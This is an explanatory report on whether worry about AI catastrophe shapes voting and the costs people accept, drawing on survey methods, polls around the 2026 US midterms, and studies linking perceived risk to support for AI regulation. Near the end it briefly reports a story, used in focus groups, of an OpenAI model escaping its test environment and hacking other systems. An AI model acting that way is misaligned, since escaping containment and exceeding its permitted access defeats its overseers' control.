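# Does worry about AI catastrophe affect how people vote and what costs they accept?

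## What it means for a worry to carry weight

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems could kill very large numbers of people, drive humanity extinct, or escape human control. The idea became widely known in the spring of 2023, when more than a thousand technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of more powerful AI systems. Shortly afterwards, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent figures in AI research and industry signed it. Pollsters began asking the public about both documents almost immediately.

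Large shares of the public call AI dangerous, yet few people name it when a pollster asks what will decide their vote. The worry may be shallow, or people may hold it sincerely but weigh it against other things, such as the cost of living, loyalty to a party, or the fear that China will build the most powerful systems first. Asking people whether AI is dangerous cannot show which explanation is right. That requires evidence of the worry's behavioral weight, meaning how much it changes a choice when other considerations or costs compete with it.

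### Belief, worry, policy and sacrifice

A person can believe that an AI catastrophe is likely, be worried about it, favor a policy to prevent it, or be willing to give something up for that policy. A person can easily have one of these attitudes without the next, though poll reports often treat them as one. For example, someone may put the chance of disaster at one in ten without worrying about it, and someone who worries a lot may still oppose regulation because she thinks the government would make things worse.

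A single survey question can mix different kinds of worry. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), a report from the think tank Rethink Priorities, discusses a YouGov question about how concerned people were that AI might end the human race. Respondents could take "concerned" to mean how likely they thought the outcome was, how bad it would be, how anxious they felt about it, or some mix of these. Elsey and Moss therefore asked about likelihood and everyday worry separately. A few weeks later, Rethink Priorities polled Americans on the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as nuclear war. It cautioned that people who agreed might not support more specific policies, and that people might support particular measures without ranking AI alongside nuclear war.

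The largest step is probably from favoring a policy to accepting its drawbacks. A respondent can support safety tests in a survey without giving anything up. That support means something different when the question says the tests would delay a new medicine by a year, even if the policy is identical.

"Catastrophe concern" here means a person's stated belief or worry that AI could cause mass death, extinction or loss of human control. It does not include general unease about AI, fear of losing a job to it, or anger about a nearby data center, though those may well affect how people vote.

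### What "predicts" means

Researchers often write that a worry "predicts" support for regulation, or a vote. They are comparing people who hold the worry with people who do not. Take three invented countries, each with 1,000 voters and one candidate who promises strict rules for AI:

| | Share worried about catastrophe | Worried voters who back the candidate | Unworried voters who back the candidate | Gap |
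|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60% | 300 of 600 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0 points |
| Country B | 60% | 360 of 600 (60%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 25 points |
| Country C | 20% | 140 of 200 (70%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 25 points |

Suppose a candidate gets exactly half the vote in each of three electorates, A, B and C. Six in ten voters are worried about AI catastrophe in both A and B, but worry predicts how people vote only in B. In A, worried and unworried people vote alike. Only a fifth of voters are worried in C, yet worry predicts the vote there as strongly as it does in B. The percentage of voters who are worried therefore doesn't show how differently worried and unworried people vote.

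It does affect how many votes are at stake. If the worry caused the gap, it would be worth 15 points to the candidate in B (60% of voters times 25 points) and only 5 points in C.

People who worry about AI might vote for a candidate who shares their worry without the worry being the cause. Distrust of big companies, for example, might make people both fear AI and like the candidate. Or they may favor the candidate first. Leeper and Robison, in *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, point out that links between issues and votes can be spurious because voters adopt the position of a candidate they already favor, or assume that the candidate shares their own. A loyal partisan whose senator starts warning about AI may start to worry about it too, and a survey taken afterwards would show that the voter and the senator share the worry, even though it didn't cause the vote.

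### Party loyalty and issue importance

A voter can worry sincerely and strongly about AI without changing her vote, because she has to choose between candidates, not individual policies. Suppose she gives her party's candidate ten points for party and gives three points to any candidate who shares her view on AI. She votes for her party even if only the other candidate shares that view. AI can change her vote only when her other considerations are nearly balanced, as in a primary between two members of the same party, and only if the candidates differ on AI and she knows it.

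In December 2016, Leeper and Robison had 743 Americans choose between fictional presidential candidates. People were about 22 percentage points more likely to choose a candidate from their own party than one from the other party. They were about 8 points less likely to choose a candidate who strongly opposed higher taxes on the wealthy than one who strongly supported them, and taxes are a familiar subject on which most people have had years to form a view.

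One might expect an issue to weigh more with people who care about it. Political scientists call this issue importance, meaning how high a person ranks an issue among those that decide their vote. It is separate from which side the person takes, so someone can favor strict AI rules but rank AI twentieth.

The evidence that stated importance changes votes is thin. Leeper and Robison examined 48 issue questions from American election surveys between 1980 and 2008. On 8 of them, closeness to a candidate on the issue was significantly more strongly linked to the vote among people who rated the issue as more important. Chance alone would produce two or three such results. Across all 48, the link differed by an average of about five points between people with high and low importance ratings. In an experiment with fictional candidates, importance ratings recorded a week earlier made no reliable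 difference on any of five issues.

Polls that ask people for their priorities may not accurately measure how much each issue matters to them. Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan (2020), in *A Choice‐Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate*, argue that respondents often mention whatever they have read or heard a lot about, and prefer to infer importance from the choices people make. Ryan and Ehlinger (2023), using a new way of identifying groups of voters who care deeply about one subject, conclude that such groups exist but are small. So a low ranking for AI does not prove that a candidate's AI policy would sway no voters, and a rising ranking may partly reflect more news about AI.

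Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking*, found that signals from a party are less likely to change people's views on issues they consider important. If few people yet consider AI important, party leaders may have more room to shape opinion on it than on, say, abortion.

### Three reasons to discount a survey answer

A pseudo-opinion is an answer that a respondent makes up on the spot about something they had not thought about. Researchers detect pseudo-opinions by asking about things that do not exist. In *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023) asked 1,288 people in Germany whether they had a mostly positive or mostly negative opinion of various organizations, six of them fictitious. About 85% offered a view of the fictitious "Environmental Court" when there was no "don't know" button, and 63% did when there was one.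 For a fictitious foundation whose name gave no hint of its purpose, the share was about 40% without the button and about 8% with it. Faster answers were more likely to be pseudo-opinions, which suggests that people were trying to finish the survey rather than work out what the court might be.

Survey respondents can lack settled opinions even about things that exist. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* found that reported views of the USA Patriot Act, the counterterrorism law of 2001, varied greatly with simple changes in wording because the public knew so little about it. Elsey and Moss raised the same doubt about their own AI questions in 2023. They wrote that the topic was complicated and probably new to most respondents, and that researchers had significant work to do to ensure that such questions elicited "meaningful attitudes, rather than pseudo-opinions". Americans have heard far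 more about AI since then, so the doubt has probably weakened for broad questions about danger, but it is harder to dismiss for questions about specifics such as a licensing scheme or an international treaty.

Agreement bias is the tendency to say yes to whatever a question proposes. It inflates the share of people who agree that AI could end humanity, and it can also create a false link between two answers. A respondent who ticks "agree" for every statement will agree that AI is a threat and that the government should regulate it, so their policy view will seem to come from fear. Pollsters can reduce the problem by giving half the sample the opposite statement, or by using a forced choice between two statements or policies.

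Hypothetical bias is the tendency to promise more in a survey than one gives when the cost is real. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in pooled analyses, it inflates stated willingness to pay by a factor of 1.2 to 3.13. That range mostly reflects surveys that ask directly what something is worth. Results were mixed for experiments in which people choose between options, with bias often negligible in health studies but significant in consumer and transport studies.

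According to the review, many choice experiments overstate how much people will pay in total, or how many will sign up at all, but get the trade-offs between features about right. The bias also seems to be worse for moral causes. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter, whose experiments the review describes, found that people overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign but not what they would pay for a voucher, perhaps because generosity toward wildlife improves their self-image. Preventing human extinction is a strongly moral cause, so it seems reasonable to expect people to overstate somewhat what they would sacrifice for it.

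### How a conjoint experiment works

Conjoint experiments are a way of making considerations compete. The researcher shows each respondent two profiles, of candidates or of policies, and asks which one they prefer. A computer draws the features of each profile at random. One invented pair might look like this:

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Republican | Democrat |
| Taxes on the wealthy | Raise them | Leave them alone |
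| AI | Pause development of more powerful systems | No new rules |
| Age | 48 | 63 |

A Democrat who picks Candidate 1 may have done so because of the candidate's tax policy, age or support for a pause, and we can't tell which from one choice. But the next respondent sees a different random pair, in which the candidate who favors a pause might be an elderly Democrat who would leave taxes alone. Over thousands of pairs, candidates who favor a pause and those who don't are similar on average in every other feature, so if people more often choose the candidates who favor a pause, the pause is the reason.

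Researchers can summarize the choices with the marginal mean, which is the share of times respondents choose a profile that has a given feature, averaged over all its other features. If 4,000 profiles include a pause and respondents choose 2,200 of them, the marginal mean for a pause is 55%. Because every choice is between two profiles, a feature that nobody cares about has a marginal mean of 50%. If "no new rules" has a marginal mean of 45%, then switching from no new rules to a pause raises a candidate's chance of being chosen in this experiment by ten percentage points, on average.

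Most conjoint studies report a difference of that kind, the average marginal component effect, which is measured from a baseline feature. *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) shows that this measure can mislead when comparing groups. For example, worried respondents might choose candidates who propose no new rules 40% of the time, those who would license AI companies 50%, and those who would pause AI 60%, while unworried respondents choose each 50% of the time. Measured from "no new rules", licensing gains ten points among the worried and nothing among the unworried, which looks like a disagreement about licensing. But both groups choose licensing equally often, and the gap arises because the worried choose the baseline less often. Comparing the groups' marginal means, which in this example are the percentages themselves, avoids this mistake.

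Random assignment in a conjoint experiment isolates the effect of a candidate's position or a policy's features, but respondents' own worry is not randomly assigned. Comparing worried and unworried respondents therefore has the same weaknesses as it does in an ordinary poll. It also matters how a study defines worry. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint study of AI regulation, first had respondents place AI on a seven-point scale from opportunity to risk, which measures general unease rather than concern about catastrophe.

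### A ladder of questions

Questions about AI policy differ in how hard they press on an opinion. From the weakest test of behavioral weight to the strongest:

1. No cost named. "Do you support a pause in the development of more powerful AI?" A yes may mean a firm conviction, a pseudo-opinion or mere politeness. Vote-intention items, which ask whether a candidate's position on AI would make the respondent more or less likely to support them, usually belong here too. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found that people often use this format to report what they already think, and not whether anything would change.

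2. A cost named on one side. "Would you support a pause even if China took the lead?" Support that survives this means more. But the wording leans against the pause, since it leaves out the risks of going ahead, and a drop in support may partly reflect the lean.

3. Costs named on both sides. "Which is closer to your view: develop AI more slowly to reduce the risk of disaster, even if the economy grows less, or develop it quickly for the sake of growth, even if the risk is higher?" This is fairer. It still lets each respondent imagine a price they would not mind paying.

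4. A cost given as an amount. "Would you support a pause if it cost your household $500 a year?" Now the researcher can vary the sum and see where support gives way. Hypothetical bias remains, because nobody sends a bill.

5. A real choice, such as a vote, a donation or a ballot measure.

A conjoint experiment's place on the ladder depends on what its profiles include. If they include something respondents would have to give up, the experiment is close to the fourth rung. If they list only attractive safety measures, respondents are choosing between benefits, so the results show which measures they like best but not what they would give up for them.

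Climate policy shows how far support for a measure in surveys can exceed the vote for it. In a 2018 survey, 68% of Americans supported making fossil-fuel companies pay a carbon tax. Washington State, which leans liberal, voted down two versions of such a tax, with 41% in favor in 2016 and 43% in 2018. In *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2019) put the average cost at $266 per person per year. They also surveyed people in Washington and elsewhere during the 2018 campaign, and estimated that real campaigns had cut support in Washington by 20 points. Their survey overpredicted the vote for the tax even among Washington respondents, though it predicted the vote for Congress correctly.

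Higher energy prices explained why the average precinct voted no, but ideology accounted for about 90% of the differences between precincts. A real vote is the most demanding test of an opinion, but also the hardest to interpret, because party, ideology and advertising all affect it at once. Campaign spending alone does not seem to explain the 2018 defeat. Opponents spent almost twice as much as supporters that year, but in 2016 supporters outspent opponents by more than two to one and lost by a wider margin.

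## Where AI ranks among the issues that decide votes

Pollsters either ask voters to pick the one or two most important issues from a list, or name a single issue and ask whether it was a factor in their vote. In most 2026 polls that used a list, fewer than 10% of respondents picked AI. Yet over half of voters in the November midterm elections told exit pollsters that AI data centers had been a major or crucial factor in their vote. Neither result shows how fear of an AI catastrophe affects people's votes, because a survey would have to ask the same people about both catastrophe and their priorities.

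### Extinction and the top two issues

The Argument, an American magazine, did this with 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Its director of political data, Lakshya Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, while 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI off their list. The other figures follow by subtraction, as percentages of all voters:

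| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Everyone else | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| All voters | 6 | 94 | 100 |

About 7% of the people who think extinction likely rank AI in their top two issues (2 in 27), against about 5% of everyone else (4 in 73). Rounding alone could create or reverse a gap that small. The 2% of voters who both think extinction likely and rank AI in their top two is the difference between two published figures, the 27% who think extinction likely and the 25% who think so but don't rank AI that high. Rounding could have shifted each figure by up to half a point, so the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 3% of all voters.

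The share of believers who rank AI as a priority could therefore be anywhere from about 4% to about 11%. At 4%, believers would be less likely than other people to do so, because at least 6% of everyone else would. At 11%, they would be more than twice as likely as other people to do so.

Sampling error adds to the doubt. The poll reached roughly 800 believers, about 60 of whom ranked AI. The gap is about two points, and with groups of this size, chance could move it by that much either way. So the published figures neither establish nor rule out that believing in extinction makes people rank AI higher.

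The 25% in the headline is also very close to what we would expect if the belief and the ranking were unrelated. Of all voters, 94% left AI off their list. If the 27% of voters who thought extinction likely did so at the same rate, the group in the headline would be 94% of 27%, or 25.4% of voters. Because so few voters ranked AI, the group would still have been 21% of voters even if everyone who ranked it had also thought extinction likely.

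None of this evidence shows that believers don't care about AI. Nearly all of them put other issues first, since even at the top of the range about nine in ten left AI out. But the list had only two places, so it can't distinguish a voter who would have put AI third from one who would have put it last. A person may also think extinction is likely but far off, or may see no difference between the candidates on AI and sensibly vote on something else. And some of the 27% may not firmly hold the belief, because a question about human extinction is the kind that can produce a pseudo-opinion. Those respondents perhaps don't care about AI, but they also aren't really worried about it.

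A poll that the news outlet Puck published the same month, *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), gives a similar ranking. Respondents ranked their top two issues from a list of 16, shown in random order. One percent put AI first and 3% put it second, for a total of 4%. Cost of living got 46%, political corruption 29%, and jobs and the economy 23%.

AI and taxes were each chosen by 4% of voters, and abortion, gun rights and education by 2% each. Voters picked two issues each, and almost half picked the cost of living, so most other issues ranked near the bottom, including some on which people hold strong views and the parties plainly differ. Abortion's low ranking probably doesn't mean that Americans don't care about it, or that a candidate could change sides on it without losing voters.

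### Three answers about one election

Polls taken around the November 3 midterms differed enough to support either side of an argument about AI's importance. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters on October 28–30, 3%, or about 30 people, named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country, according to Raw Story's *'Major reason' for potential 'blue tsunami' emerges* (2026). The most common answer was the cost of living, which is unsurprising given that 51% were dissatisfied with their own finances.

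A few days later, exit polls asked people who had just voted how much data centers had mattered to their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, then surveyed people after the election about what had driven their vote. Mills (2026) reported for Newsweek, in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, that Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, told a webinar AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent".

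| Poll | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, October 28–30 | 1,000 registered voters | Most important issue facing the country | 3% name AI data centers |
| Exit polls, November 3 | People who had voted | How much of a factor AI data centers were in their vote | Over half say a major or crucial factor |
| Cygnal, after the election | Number not given in Newsweek's account | What drove their vote | 1% name AI |

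The three questions differ in subject and format. NBC's was about the country, and a person can think an issue is the country's biggest problem without voting on it. Cygnal's was about AI, while the other two were about data centers, which many people judge by their electricity bills and water supply. But the format probably matters most. A list limits how many issues respondents can choose, while a factor question lets them judge each issue separately. If 100 voters all care most about prices and 55 of them also call data centers a major factor, data centers will score zero on a list with one choice and 55% on a factor question.

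The factor question tends to overstate an issue's importance because it raises a subject people might not have thought of, and they can say yes without giving anything up. Graham and Coppock's finding about vote-intention questions probably applies here too. A lifelong Democrat who was never going to vote for anyone else can call data centers a "major factor" simply because she dislikes them.

*Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in the Associated Press's (AP) survey of voters, roughly half called the cost of living crucial to their vote, and roughly half said the same of government corruption. These figures use a similar scale to the exit-poll figure for data centers but count only "crucial" answers, while the exit-poll figure combines "crucial" and "major." An issue can be a factor for most voters and still rank well behind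 several others.

Christian Britschgi argued in the libertarian magazine Reason the day after the election that lists of issues can make one look smaller than it is. Voters' main complaint about data centers is that they may raise electricity prices, he wrote, so some of the anger about them gets counted under the cost of living. He added that 3% is a lot for a subject that no one would have named in 2024. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Alex Lundry (2026), a pollster who compared three Election Day surveys, made the same connection but drew the opposite conclusion, calling the midterms an affordability election with data centers as the part that voters could see.

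The two accounts disagree less than it seems. If data centers mattered because of electricity bills, labeling the effect "AI" or "prices" hardly changes what happened. The label does matter when the question is concern about catastrophe. On either account, the exit-poll majority mostly reflects something other than fear of losing control of AI, so it would be a mistake to read it as a majority voting on AI risk. Headlines can make that mistake easier. EPIC's *56% Cite AI in Vote, Yet Big Tech May Win* (2026), a privacy nonprofit's notice relaying another outlet's coverage, seems to refer to the same exit-poll result, but its title refers to AI, while the pollsters referred to data centers.

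Worry about data centers may still overlap with worry about AI catastrophe. At the Newsweek webinar, Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued that broader anxieties about AI influenced how people saw data centers. Buchanan's focus groups called them "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some participants wondered about surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard voters complain that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control. That complaint is at least related to the fear that AI will escape human control, but it is far from a belief in extinction, and nobody has measured how much of the opposition to data centers comes from such fears.

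Voters can rank AI low and still care about AI policy. Cygnal's respondents put AI last among the things that drove their vote, but when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, they placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Mills gives neither the exact wording nor the sample size, so the result deserves only modest weight.

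### Against the data center, for the party

Exit polls can also compare how people feel about an issue with how they voted. CBS News found that big majorities opposed having a data center built in their community, both nationally and in every Senate battleground. Most opponents backed Democrats. But most people who identified as Republicans were also opposed, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

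National figures show that few Republicans could have voted Democratic because of data centers. In ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), which covers about 79,500 respondents, 93% of self-identified Republicans voted for a Republican House candidate and 6% for a Democrat. If just over half of Republicans opposed a local data center, and all of the 6% who voted for a Democrat were among them, then at most about one opponent in eight voted for a Democrat. The share who did so because of data centers must be much smaller, since Republicans had many other reasons to defect in a bad year for their party.

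This is what one would expect if party counts for far more than any single issue, as it did in Leeper and Robison's experiment. These Republicans may still have been sincere. On the same day, voters rejected data centers in nearly all of the local measures where they could do so without abandoning their party. Members of Congress also don't usually decide what gets built locally. The candidates' positions on data centers may have been too similar to affect many votes. Britschgi suggested in Reason that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out. Mamo noted that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had both grown more skeptical of data centers as the election approached.

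The link between opposing data centers and voting Democratic is weak evidence that the issue won votes. CBS News (2026) reported that in Ohio's Senate race, where data centers were a campaign issue, voters who opposed having one in their community chose the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, who won. Education could produce much of this pattern by itself, because voters with more education were more likely both to oppose data centers and to vote Democratic. In Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), a survey from July, 79% of voters with postgraduate degrees opposed data centers, compared with 37% of those with a high school degree. In the national figures from ABC News, voters with advanced degrees chose Democrats by 66% to 32%, while high school graduates chose Republicans by 54% to 43%.

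A general swing toward one party has a similar effect. A Hart Research poll for the advocacy group Climate Power found that battleground voters preferred Democrats on AI data centers by 21 points (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). But NBC's exit polls found Democrats ahead on almost every issue, with immigration as the exception (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, Washington Examiner, 2026). Voters who have decided to support a party tend to say that it would handle most things better, so the Democrats' lead on data centers may be as much a result of how people voted as a cause of it.

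All of this evidence concerns buildings people can see and bills they have to pay. If such a concrete objection moved few Republicans out of their party, fear of extinction would probably have moved even fewer, though nobody tested that in November.

### No November question about catastrophe

The October and November questions described so far were about AI as an issue or about data centers, and none measured worry about catastrophe. A voter could have called either one important without ever having thought about extinction, so the answers cannot show whether people who feared a catastrophe voted differently from people who didn't.

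The AP Voter Poll was the most likely place for a question about AI catastrophe. It surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). In a sample that size, a group making up 1% of voters would include about 800 people, enough to compare with everyone else. The results that drew coverage were about the economy, the cost of living, corruption and President Trump. About four in ten voters said they meant their vote to oppose Trump. No finding from the poll about AI catastrophe has surfaced.

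Surveys from the weeks before the 2026 midterms again put other issues ahead of AI. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the economy and living costs ranked well above AI among people's concerns in polling by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.

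The poll that came closest to the subject was by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, which asked 1,000 registered voters at the end of September about superintelligent AI, defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it if they did. The second figure measures a conditional form of concern about catastrophe, because respondents could expect humans to lose control of superintelligent AI if it were built, yet doubt that it ever will be.

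These opinions alone don't support Mousicos's inference that fear of AI could steer the midterms, because a majority could worry about control of AI and still vote on the price of groceries. In The Argument's poll, 27% of respondents thought extinction likely, but almost none of that group made AI a priority.

### An idle worry, or one that could move

One possible reading of the low rankings is that people say extinction is likely when a pollster raises it, but don't act as though they believe it, and vote on prices, healthcare and corruption instead. The lists from Puck, NBC and Cygnal are consistent with this, as are The Argument's figures, in which people who thought extinction was likely ranked AI at about the same rate as everyone else. If so, a politician who ignored catastrophic risk would lose very little support.

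Jain drew a different conclusion from his own poll. He thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives, but that opinion can shift quickly once they do. He compared this to the end of Roe v. Wade, the 1973 Supreme Court ruling that protected the right to abortion nationwide until the Court overturned it in June 2022. Ending Roe was already unpopular, he said, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans that year until it happened. People can hold an opinion for years with almost no effect on their vote until an event makes them act on it.

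Some evidence suggests that opinion about AI can move that fast. In Emerson College Polling's surveys, opposition to data centers rose from 42% in December 2025 to 63% in July 2026. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau 2026), a report from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September, more than double the share in December. AI still ranked far below the cost of living and jobs. The 16% isn't comparable with the 6% in The Argument's poll or the 4% in Puck's, because those polls asked voters for their top two issues, but the rise since December is informative.

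Concern about AI in general and about data centers did rise, though. In Navigator's survey, opposition to local data center construction grew amid worries about energy and water. That supports Jain's idea that harm moves opinion when people can feel it, as they do with a higher electricity bill every month. The idea's main weakness when applied to extinction is that nobody can feel extinction in advance. A smaller disaster would have to make the worry real, and voters would have to see that disaster as a sign of something worse to come. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, feared that it would take a crisis to make the public care more. Job losses might make people care sooner, but they would care about AI as an economic issue.

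Jain's argument is also hard to test before a serious AI accident happens, because a low ranking for AI today fits both his account and the view that believing in catastrophe doesn't affect votes. The best evidence would come from interviewing the same people before and after such an accident, to see whether those who had already thought catastrophe likely changed their priorities more than the rest. If they didn't, the earlier belief probably had little effect. Jain himself said that anyone who claims to know the political implications is lying.

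Blame for an AI disaster might also be less clear than it was for the end of Roe. The Supreme Court overturned Roe in a single decision, and the two parties had been on opposite sides of abortion for decades, so angry voters knew whom to punish. After an AI disaster, they might blame a company, a foreign government, or politicians of both parties. Many of the Americans in Navigator's September survey didn't trust either party to handle AI and data centers.

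## Whether catastrophe or nearer harms move people

A voter who fears that AI could end humanity may also worry about her job, her children's safety or her electricity bill. If she supports strict rules for AI, any of these worries could be the reason. To find out whether fear of catastrophe has its own effect, researchers would have to compare people who share the nearer worries but differ in how much they fear catastrophe. Most studies either combine the worries into one score or look only at the nearer ones.

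### Which worry is more common

Catastrophe can appear to be one of the most common worries about AI or one of the rarer ones, depending on how a poll words the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released in September 2026, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a YouGov poll a few months earlier, only 22% agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligent AI, and 50% disagreed. Warnings about rogue AI agents had made news shortly before the Quinnipiac poll, but most of the gap probably comes from the wording, since people can be concerned about extinction without expecting it.

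Worry about jobs also depends on how the question is worded. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) found 79% of Americans concerned that young people would find fewer jobs because of AI, and 56% concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year. Only 52% were concerned about losing a job within a year for any reason, though that figure should be at least as high as the 56% because it includes losing a job to AI. Some of the gap may be noise, but mentioning AI probably prompted some of the worry.

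*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a poll that asked about both kinds of harm. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents could call both important, so the poll doesn't show which they would put first.

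Fear of catastrophe doesn't seem to displace worry about nearer harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran experiments with about 10,800 people and found that those who read apocalyptic warnings stayed concerned about present harms. Participants consistently put threats such as bias, misinformation and job loss ahead of extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this result to argue that concerns about AI tend to go together. If so, it is hard to isolate the effect of any one concern, because only the few people who have one fear without the other can show which fear matters.

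### Perceived risk and support for bans

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed comparison of individuals. It uses a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to examine who supported slowing AI down and who supported banning its most advanced forms. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Support for slowing AI is the average rating of three statements about public campaigns and government regulation. Support for bans is the average rating of three statements about banning AI smarter than humans, data centers large enough to train it, and sentient AI.

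Bullock and colleagues used regression to estimate how strongly each factor is linked to support among people who are alike on the other factors. The table shows the difference in support, in standard deviations, when a factor is one standard deviation higher. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary.

| Factor | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
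| Trust in government to regulate AI | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |

People who scored about 1.6 points (one standard deviation) higher on the seven-point scale of perceived risk than otherwise similar people were about 0.8 points more favorable to slowing AI and about one point more favorable to bans. Demographics, political orientation and exposure to AI explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in support. Adding the three kinds of trust raised that to 28% for slowing AI and 20% for bans, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46% for both.

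The result for trust in government partly reflects views of government competence, because two of the three questions in that score are about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question that mentions trust, both coefficients fell to 0.08. People may therefore support regulation partly because they expect it to work, regardless of what they fear.

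This study's measure of perceived risk is much broader than concern about catastrophe. It averages agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations. Someone who rates the extinction statement 7 and the other three 3 gets the same average, 4, as someone who rates extinction 1 and the others 5. The regression therefore treats them as equally worried, though only the first expects extinction. The seven-country study *Governing Artificial Intelligence* also links perceived risk to the regulation people choose, but its risk question is even more general.

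Bullock and colleagues' data are public, so anyone could enter the extinction statement into the regression separately from the other three. That would show whether the extinction statement adds anything to general fear of harm. It wouldn't separate worry about extinction from worry about job loss or electricity bills, because the regression has no measure of either.

### Why two linked attitudes prove little

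Even if the extinction statement did predict support for a ban, a general dislike of AI could explain the link. If that dislike correlated at 0.8 with both perceived risk and support for bans, those two would correlate at 0.64 (0.8 times 0.8) even if neither influenced the other. Bullock and colleagues found that same correlation before adding controls. Their controls for trust in chatbots, robots and other AI remove only the part of the dislike that those questions capture.

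Agreement bias may also have strengthened the link. For all four risk statements and all three ban statements, agreeing raises the respondent's score. The score for slowing AI includes one statement that opposes regulation, so a respondent who agrees with everything gets a less extreme score. That may partly explain why perceived risk is more strongly linked to bans than to slowing AI. Bullock and colleagues ran a statistical check that suggested the problem was limited, but they acknowledged the check wasn't definitive. They also said they couldn't test cause and effect with their data, and called for measures of real-world behavior.

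The larger problem is that respondents gave nothing up, so the link can't show how much fear affects what people do. It would look the same whether fearful people would sacrifice a great deal for a ban or forget about it after the survey.

People can also want AI regulated without fearing it. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Even the people who use AI most and those who view it most favorably largely wanted more. With support already this high among people who aren't worried, fear can't raise it much further, though it might still affect how hard people push for regulation.

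Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a similar result from focus groups held in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions to messages about AI. Participants backed six policies, including a "kill switch" and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Warnings from the heads of AI companies did not persuade conservatives that catastrophe was plausible.

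Before the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophe now seemed plausible to them. This fits Jain's expectation that events will move opinion more than arguments do, though Engagious also changed other parts of the script, and the groups were small. We can also learn little about support for policy from the change in fear, because participants in the first round had supported the measures without it.

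### Choosing between messages

Some campaigners have concluded that talking about extinction is a poor way to get the public to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend starting with harms close to people's lives and using the resulting public pressure to win rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. For example, safety tests introduced to protect children from chatbots might later help identify more dangerous systems.

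Their main evidence is a survey of 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. It compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages drawn at random and picked the most and the least compelling. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

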